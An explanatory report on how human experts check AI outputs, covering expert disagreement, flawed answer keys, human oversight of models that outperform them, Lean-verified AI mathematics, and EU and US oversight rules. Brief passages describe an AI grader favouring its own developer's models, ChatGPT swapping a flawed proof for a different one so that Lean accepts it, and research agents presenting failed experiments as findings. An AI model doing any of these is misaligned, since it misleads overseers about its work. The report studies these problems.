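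Physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They split on only 13.4% of cases where the sole uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, about the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Medical specialty made little difference. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, since the type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of the rest comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

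Agreement is no better when professionals judge whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting legal documents or planning a factory layout. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between experts was 70.8%.

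The 70.8% figure includes partial agreement, so it isn't the share of cases in which two graders gave the same verdict. A preference for the model scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human 0, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. A grader who declares a tie therefore half agrees with one who prefers the model. Two graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would average about 56% agreement. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. If that pattern holds, graders will disagree more as models improve.

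Detailed instructions can increase agreement between experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had senior experts write standards for judging how AI models report the news, then asked pairs of other experts to apply them. The researchers aimed for agreement of at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

| What the experts judged | Alpha on the test set |
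|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 |

An alpha of 0.72 on a yes-or-no verdict corresponds to about 86% agreement if both verdicts are equally common. These are good results for a subject as contentious as political neutrality. But the experts were applying someone else's rules, so their agreement shows that the rules are clear, not that they are right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could define neutrality differently. The breast pathologists, by contrast, received no standard definitions and diagnosed as they would at work.

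### Errors in answer keys that experts wrote

Expert vetting can miss errors even in mathematics, where a question usually has one right answer that anyone with enough skill can verify. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI's 12 June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

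A model that reasons correctly can lose marks if the question or the stored answer is wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged. An example helps explain why. If a yes-or-no answer key is right 85% of the time and its errors are random, a checker who is 90% accurate scores 78%, and one who is 80% accurate scores 71%. The better checker still scores higher, but both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. Given enough questions, an employer could use such a key to choose between candidates, but not to tell whether either candidate removes more errors than they add.

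Even in mathematics, people disagree about how serious an error is. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the benchmark's first public example problem nonsense as stated. The problem's author conceded that one formula was nonsense but thought it too strong to call the whole problem nonsense. Mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs accepted those with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some proofs fell on the edge of that "somewhat murky threshold", according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

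In medicine, it can be hard to tell a wrong label from a difference of opinion. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that two radiologists reviewed labels in two public collections of chest X-rays, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of them. The radiologists disagreed with each other in 47 cases. In 40 of those, one accepted the label, while the other found nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the disease. If an AI system had given the same answer as the label in those 40 cases, one radiologist would have approved it and the other would have overruled it.

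### Who is entitled to give the answer?

Disputes about standing often arise because a decision involves questions from different fields. *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* examined Canadian cases in which pathologists at a second institution had reviewed a patient's tissue. Pathologists can say whether the diagnosis changed, but oncologists decide whether the change matters for treatment. When oncologists rated the importance of the changes, the weighted kappa was 0.36 between two medical oncologists and 0.20 between two radiation oncologists. A hospital counting serious diagnostic errors would first have to decide whose judgment of seriousness to use.

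The same issue arises between generalists and specialists within one field. In *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014) compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's later review. They describe the differences as "variability" in the title, since calling them "errors by general pathologists" would assume that the specialist was right.

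The case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor, shows what can happen when a practitioner answers a statistician's question. Two of Clark's sons died as babies, and in 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering them. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, a figure he got by squaring an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for one such death.

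Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, but a genetic or environmental cause could make a second death in the same family much more likely. In 2001 the Royal Statistical Society said publicly that the figure had no statistical basis. It also warned that jurors could mistake the figure for the probability that Clark was innocent, when they needed to compare how likely two cot deaths were with how likely two murders were, since both are very rare. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results, but also criticised the statistic.

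Meadow was an eminent paediatrician, and his knowledge of child deaths was relevant to the case, but it gave him no special authority over whether to multiply two probabilities. An AI system can prompt a similar dispute. A nurse who has seen a sepsis alert save someone's life and a statistician who has counted 24 false alerts for each true one may both claim to know whether the system works. They have evidence on different questions, namely what happens when an alert is right and how often alerts are right.

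People affected by a decision sometimes know things the professionals have missed. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government banned the sale of sheep from there. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, because scientists believed the soil would soon bind the caesium. That was true of clay soils but not of the acidic, peaty soils on the hills, and some restrictions remained until 2012.

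The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, describes how scientists tested a treatment by fencing sheep into small plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep don't thrive when penned in, and the scientists later abandoned the experiments. The farmers couldn't have measured caesium, but they knew how sheep live on those hills. Similarly, someone an AI system has marked as a fraud risk may know that their record has been mixed up with a relative's. Their word alone doesn't prove it, but a checker who has only the record may have no other way to find out.

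### Why disagreement makes checkers hard to score

Mistakes in the reference standard distort a checker's measured catch rate and false override rate. Suppose an AI system produces 2,000 yes-or-no outputs, and 100 of them are wrong. An expert who is right 85% of the time supplies the reference standard, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| | Expert marks the AI right | Expert marks the AI wrong |
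|---|---|---|
| AI is right (1,900) | 1,615 | 285 |
| AI is wrong (100) | 15 | 85 |

A perfect checker overrides the 100 wrong outputs and no others. But the expert marks 370 outputs as wrong, and the checker overrides only 85 of those, so the checker's measured catch rate is 23%. The checker agrees with the expert on 1,700 outputs, or 85%. Someone who accepts everything without reading it agrees with the expert on 1,630, or 81.5%. An organisation using this test could easily conclude that careful checking is hardly worth paying for.

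*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score the same as someone who answers at random.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists read the same transcripts and followed the same guidelines, but their agreement about which flags mattered was only slight to fair. The system's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

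*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested whether AI helped non-experts label medical images. AI assistance significantly improved their accuracy as measured against the original labels. When the researchers rescored the same decisions against a consensus of independent radiologists, the improvement was small and no longer statistically significant. The personality traits that seemed to predict accuracy also changed. More extraverted people did worse when scored against the original labels but not against the radiologists' consensus, so an employer who used the first result to select checkers would have turned away extraverts for no good reason.

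### How overrides lose their force

A checker's decisions are easier to contest when nobody can say how accurate the checker is. Suppose an AI system calls a biopsy benign and a pathologist correctly changes the diagnosis to atypia. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, 35% of readings of biopsies with atypia were "benign". The system's supplier could therefore quite easily find a qualified pathologist who honestly thinks the override was a mistake.

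Overriding an AI output is more visible than accepting it, because an override usually delays something or costs money, and many organisations ask for a written reason. Someone could in principle contest an acceptance just as easily, but a checker who expects to defend every override and never an acceptance has a reason to accept doubtful outputs.

An organisation can also choose a reviewer who is likely to agree with it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that most physicians graded HealthBench answers about equally leniently, with differences between individuals explaining only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. But the average physician judged that answers met the criteria about 76% of the time, and the analysis implies a standard deviation between physicians of about 6.6 percentage points, so a physician two standard deviations more lenient than average would judge that they did about 89%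 of the time. All of these physicians were qualified, so a company that hired only the most lenient could still truthfully say that a doctor had reviewed every answer.

Someone who wants a certain verdict can also improve their chances by asking for repeated opinions. If 35% of pathologists would call a particular biopsy benign, asking three of them gives a 73% chance of hearing "benign" at least once. Even a manager acting in good faith may end up with the reviewers who object least, by repeatedly rehiring those who cause the fewest delays.

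Finally, when two checkers disagree, the simplest course is to let the AI's output stand. This settles the disagreement in favor of the system they were supposed to be checking, but it doesn't always increase the total number of errors. In the example from the first section, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each checker catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the right outputs. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

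| Who can change an output | Errors missed | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 25 | 28.5 | 53.5 |
| Two checkers, only if both object | 37.5 | 0.9 | 38.4 |
| Two checkers, with a third person to break ties | 25 | 2.5 | 27.5 |

Letting the AI break ties leaves fewer errors than relying on one checker, because two people rarely spoil the same right output. But it also lets through 50% more AI errors, so it is the worse choice if a missed cancer matters far more than an unnecessary test. Having a third person break ties leaves fewer errors in total than letting the AI do it. The checkers then miss 25 AI errors, the same number as one checker, and spoil only two or three right outputs. The third person would have to look at about 80 of the 1,000 outputs. The advantage would be smaller if all three tended to make the same mistakes.

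AI systems can also break ties by grading other AI systems' work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader was also faster and cheaper. But it was based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when grading work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often rate their own answers more highly, and they still recommend using human experts.

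### When is disagreement useful?

Disagreement can show where a check needs more work. The HealthBench results suggest that when two doctors disagree about an AI answer, the first question should be whether they had enough information. If the conversation doesn't include the patient's age or other medicines, getting those details is likely to help more than asking a third doctor to guess.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* separates disagreements that someone should resolve from those worth keeping. If two clinicians disagree about whether an AI-written note preserved an instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made a mistake, and a third person can read the note and settle it. If they disagree about whether the note is complete enough, both may have good reasons, and a single "correct" label would hide that.

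Panels work best when their members judge independently before they talk. One of the biopsies in the study by Elmore and colleagues contained a tiny area of invasive cancer. Two of the three panel members missed it at first, so a majority vote would have recorded the wrong diagnosis. The panel confirmed the cancer when they discussed the slide. Discussion can also lead to a wrong verdict, if a senior member persuades the others to drop a correct objection. If the panel keeps its original verdicts, someone can at least notice this later.

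Panels also take a lot of time. The three pathologists each read all 240 biopsies alone, then held four full-day meetings. A hospital can't do that for every scan, so it needs some way to choose cases. It could choose the ones where the reader has doubts. Elmore and colleagues' participants matched the panel 82% of the time when they didn't want a second opinion and 63% of the time when they did, so their doubts were informative. But they didn't want a second opinion on most readings, so those readings still accounted for nearly half of all disagreements with the panel. A hospital could find some of those disagreements by also sending a random sample of cases for a second reading.

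Adjudication, in which a more senior person decides, is quicker. Goldfarb and colleagues used a senior expert to settle individual disagreements and revised their standards when the same kind kept recurring. Where experts differed for reasons that seemed good, their procedure was to consult a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. They admit that expert consensus is not the same as truth, that another panel might have reached different answers, and that reducing each case to one label loses meaningful ambiguity. They plan to mark ambiguous cases.

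If five doctors split three to two over an AI recommendation, recording the split lets evaluators distinguish an answer that a minority prefers from one that nobody would defend. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes scoring AI diagnoses against the range of expert opinions instead of a single reference, after finding that experts often differed from each other more than the AI differed from their consensus. The same method could protect a checker from being marked wrong for an override that two of five colleagues supported. It would also make a careless checker harder to criticise, since almost any verdict on a contested case falls within the range.

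A record of dissent helps only if someone returns to it when the outcome is known. For breast biopsies, that might mean comparing the minority's diagnoses with what surgeons later found. Some outcomes never become known, or depend on the decision itself. If a bank rejects a loan application, for example, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

None of these methods works well when the dispute is about who counts as an expert, because someone still has to choose the panel. A panel of paediatricians could have unanimously approved the figure of 1 in 73 million if none of them saw the problem with squaring. It helps to break the decision into parts before anyone reviews an output. In a dispute over a sepsis alert, a statistician could estimate how often the alert is wrong, nurses could describe how false alerts affect their work, and patients could say how they weigh an unnecessary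 treatment against a missed infection. They might still disagree about whether to keep using the system, so the hospital would have to name someone to decide.

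## What can experts check when the system outperforms them?

When two equally good pathologists disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, but when a checker disagrees with an AI system that has a better record, the checker is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a radiologist checking scans for fractures is wrong 10% of the time, while the software is wrong 5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the radiologist overrides the software at every disagreement, the radiologist corrects 90% of the software's errors (the catch rate, *c*) and overturns 10% of its correct answers (the false override rate, *f*).

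The probability that a disagreement reveals an AI error is

*ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

In 1,000 scans, the software makes 50 mistakes. The radiologist disagrees with 45 of them and with 95 of the 950 correct readings. The software is therefore wrong in only 45 of the 140 disagreements, or 32%.

| AI error rate | Disagreements per 1,000 scans | Share of disagreements that are AI errors | Share of agreements that are AI errors |
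|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 180 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 108 | 8% | 0.1% |

When the software and the radiologist disagree, the software is more likely to be right if its error rate is below the radiologist's 10%. If the radiologist overrides it every time, the final answers are all the radiologist's, so the error rate stays at 10% however good the software becomes.

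A disagreement between the expert and the software is still a good reason to look again. When the software is wrong on 5% of scans, the 14% of scans on which they disagree contain 90% of its errors, so a hospital could send those scans for a further test.

A radiologist who is less accurate than the software overall may also know when their own judgment is reliable. If they are wrong on only 1% of the scans they feel sure about, and the software is still wrong on 5% of those scans, then the software is wrong in 84% of their disagreements on them. But this works only if the radiologist is in fact more accurate when they feel sure.

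### Shared blind spots

The radiologist and the software look at the same image, so both may miss a faint fracture. Developers also often train software on radiologists' readings, so it can repeat the radiologists' mistakes.

Suppose the radiologist is still wrong on 100 of the 1,000 scans but now makes the same mistake as the software on 25 of them, up from five. The catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. The two disagree on 100 scans, and the software is wrong on 25 of those. Its other 25 errors are among the 900 scans on which they agree, so even careful review of the disagreements won't find them. The hospital would need later test results or a second look at some of the scans on which the two agreed.

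### Is the system a peer, an authority or an instrument?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. Many think a peer's disagreement should make a person less confident. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020), draw on this debate to discuss a clinician whose diagnosis conflicts with an algorithm's. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, and one may point out something the other missed. The clinician can't question an opaque algorithm's verdict in this way. Grote and Berens argue that the resulting uncertainty could undermine the clinician's authority.

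In *Responsibility, Second Opinions and Peer-Disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a practical rule for doctors who use an AI system for a second opinion. The doctor goes ahead if the system's output matches their own judgment and asks another human if it doesn't.

The rule works well in the example with unrelated mistakes. If a second radiologist, also wrong 10% of the time, decides the 140 disputed scans, 19 errors remain in 1,000 scans, compared with 50 for the software alone. But if the software is wrong only 1% of the time, the rule leaves about 12 errors, compared with 10 for the software alone. With these two radiologists, the rule reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

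Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand replied in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so agreement needs scrutiny too. This objection is stronger the more mistakes the doctor and the system share. In the example with shared blind spots, Kempt and Nagel's rule leaves at least 25 errors, because no second radiologist sees those scans. Reviewing every agreement would remove most of the time the system saves, but reviewing a random sample would at least show how common shared errors are.

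Others think a system that outperforms doctors has a claim to be treated as an authority. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), argue that doctors would have at least a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the system's. They see this as a problem, because a doctor who can't explain a verdict can't help a patient make an informed choice. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues object in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding, which they think AI systems lack, though a person and a system together might have it.

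If two parties have the same evidence and one is right more often, following that one produces fewer errors, whether or not it understands anything. This argument for deferring to the system is much weaker when a doctor has evidence that the system lacks. Suppose 5% of the chest X-rays that software calls normal come from patients with a collapsed lung. A patient with one of these X-rays is short of breath and has pain on one side, a combination ten times as common in people with a collapsed lung as in those without. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to these symptoms, the probability of a collapsed lung rises from 5% to about 34%. The doctor then has good reason to order another scan, even if the software reads X-rays far better than they do.

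A doctor can also treat the system as an instrument, like a blood test. Doctors don't usually dispute a blood test result by redoing the analysis, but they might ask whether the laboratory mixed up the samples. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if there is good evidence that the process behind it is reliable. A doctor whom the system outperforms can still check that evidence, for example by asking whether the developers tested the software on patients similar to the one being treated. This helps less when the software gives a surprising result on an ordinary case, because even a reliable instrument is sometimes wrong.

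The three views fit different parts of a doctor's work. A doctor might reasonably defer to the software on what an image shows, rely on their own examination of the patient, and treat the combined diagnosis as open to challenge by a colleague.

### Can people judge answers beyond their own knowledge?

Researchers want to know whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than any expert, but they can't easily test this directly because nobody could score the results. Ajeya Cotra's *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021) proposed a workaround now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get correct answers with the model's help, and the experts then score those answers.

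Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a version of this in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam questions, or questions about a long story they had no time to finish. They did better than the model alone or people without it, which seemed to show that even simple conversation could help people supervise a model.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues questioned that interpretation in a preprint, *Confirmation bias* (2025), and presented a shorter version (2026) at the AI conference AAAI. They reanalysed the transcripts for the exam questions and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, so cross-examining the model didn't seem to be what helped. They suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Harder questions might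 also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

If a person answers the questions they are certain about and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the combination can outperform either alone, even if no one detects a flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model is right 70% of the time, including on the questions the person can't answer. Together they score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, the combined score is 99.3%, so the person adds only 0.3 percentage points.

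Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer unaided. In the first, 192 people answered two-choice questions after chatting with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Those who only chatted got 69% right, significantly worse than the model. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers got 73% right, not significantly different from the model. The preprint reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

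The main experiment gave people much better conditions for checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into or from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from the model about what to look up.

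| | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who did their own research | 74% |
| People who also had the model's suggestions | 73% |

Each person did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question. On average, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Participants moved less strongly towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But on average, their confidence in its wrong answers still rose after they had done research intended to test those answers. Many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support. One, who had researched a medical question, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

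Looking things up is more useful for catching an invented citation than a misapplied legal rule. A person without legal training can find the rule and still not see that an exception matters. The model's suggestions didn't solve this problem. On the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods with lay judges, and that experts might be less prone to this bias. Current models are much stronger than the one they used, so errors could be rarer but harder for an outsider to recognise.

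### What does a proof checker settle?

Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean to check a proof even if no one can follow it. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as computer code, and the program checks whether every step follows, by fixed rules, from accepted axioms and earlier results. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.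 Mathematicians had to check the rest by reading the arguments. Earlier that year, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such research-level proofs is "hard to establish without expert review".

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

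These 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the release, but that figure isn't an estimate of its error rate, because specialists had barely begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and judged their relevance, which Lean can't assess. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one of those had a Lean proof.

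A valid proof can be hard to learn from. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about which computing tasks are hard even to solve approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that it had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human yet understood it or nearly any of the other proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, found much of the manuscript unclear on first reading and complained that it mentioned earlier work without explaining its use.

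Another manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, described the proof as still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

### Does the formal statement say what mathematicians meant?

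A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement written in the code, which may differ from the question people wanted to answer. In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its AI system had solved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a proof checker accepted the solution. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős discussed the problem in three papers but left out an important hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result. The system had correctly proved this easier version, and it took people who knew the problem's history to notice the difference.

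Comparing statements is usually much less work than checking a proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean code, with the company's model Claude. A day later, two organisations that support Lean certified both the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

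They could work so quickly because mathematicians had already stated the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version, and that several proof checkers then examined the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it.

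New or complicated statements require more judgment. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It asked five outside physicists to assess the work. They checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

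OpenAI chose those physicists. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the company's own mathematical advisory panel has recommended that AI companies not select individuals for early access to results. The risks the panel named included biased selection and borrowed reputation, in which a company's claim gains credibility from the people the company picks.

### Does the written proof match the one the computer checked?

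A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That factorisation gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean accepted the code even though the written proof was wrong.

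When the only test is whether Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, an AI system that reaches a flawed step has to replace it to pass, but the new argument need not resemble the old one.

Bastounis and colleagues then examined a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had announced the proof in September 2026, before the release of the 722 manuscripts. One step in the written paper limits the size of a solution and its derivatives using four additional derivatives of a given function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker than the paper's claim. In another step, the code and the paper use different methods and reach different bounds.

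Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore accept the theorem without knowing whether the paper they are studying proves it.

| Question | What can settle it |
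|---|---|
| Does every step of the formal proof follow? | A proof checker |
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians meant? | People who know the problem, or comparison with a statement they have already agreed on |
| Does the written paper contain the same argument as the code? | Someone who can read both closely |
| Is the result new and worth knowing? | People who know the field |

AI can help with some questions that a proof checker leaves open. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in the two steps, it described them in about three minutes each. The researchers still had to confirm its findings by hand, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

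### Judging research without a proof checker

Most fields have nothing like Lean. In machine learning, for instance, a reader has to judge whether the experiments support the conclusion and whether the question was worth asking. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could produce research that would satisfy such a reader.

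An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

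Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems without help. But they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

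The reviewers were unusually well prepared to notice these faults because they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers to a conference and report only the accepted ones.

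The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the humans. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer could recognise a good one.

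The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they might have undervalued a different approach. Given the faults they described, bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, but two papers are too few to say much about AI research in general. The agents' work was also clearly worse than the reviewers' own, and experts may find it harder to recognise work that is better than theirs, especially if it uses an unfamiliar method. The procedure also takes days of an expert's time for each paper and works only for questions that someone has already spent months trying to answer.

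## Whom do laws and professional rules name as the checker?

Laws and professional rules mostly identify the checker by a role, a profession or a general word such as "competence". None of the main European and American texts requires an organisation to show that its checkers catch AI errors.

| Text | Who may check | Proof of ability | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People with the necessary competence, training and authority | None specified | What counts as competence |
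| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to regulators | None specified | How thorough the review must be |
| US exemption for medical software | A health care professional | None beyond professional status | Whether that person would notice an error |
| US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 | An expert witness | A judge assesses the witness's qualifications and methods | Which field's experts can vouch for software |
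| American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer using the tool | A law licence and a reasonable understanding of the tool | How much to verify |

The legal effect of having a checker also differs between these texts. Under the AI Act, an organisation with a checker must still meet its other duties. Under data protection law and the US medical software exemption, having a checker can exempt a decision or a program from some of the strictest rules, which gives organisations a reason to claim that someone is checking.

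### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score borrowers. It assigns some duties to the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 covers the provider's design. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

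- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A provider can supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing whether anyone will notice a wrong output. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes several ways regulators could test this, from simple checklists to experiments on how well oversight works.

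Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act defines none of these terms. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a private commentary, takes competence to mean domain expertise, training to mean training on the particular system, and authority to mean that the person can overrule the system without asking permission.

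That interpretation is sensible, but others are possible. Recital 91, in the Act's explanatory introduction, links competence to "an adequate level of AI literacy". A bank could therefore argue that a loan officer is competent despite knowing little about software, or that a data analyst is competent despite never having approved a loan.

Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The EU weakened it in July 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out both versions, providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but needn't guarantee any specific level in any individual. The recitals of the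 European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the reasons for the change, which are that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller companies.

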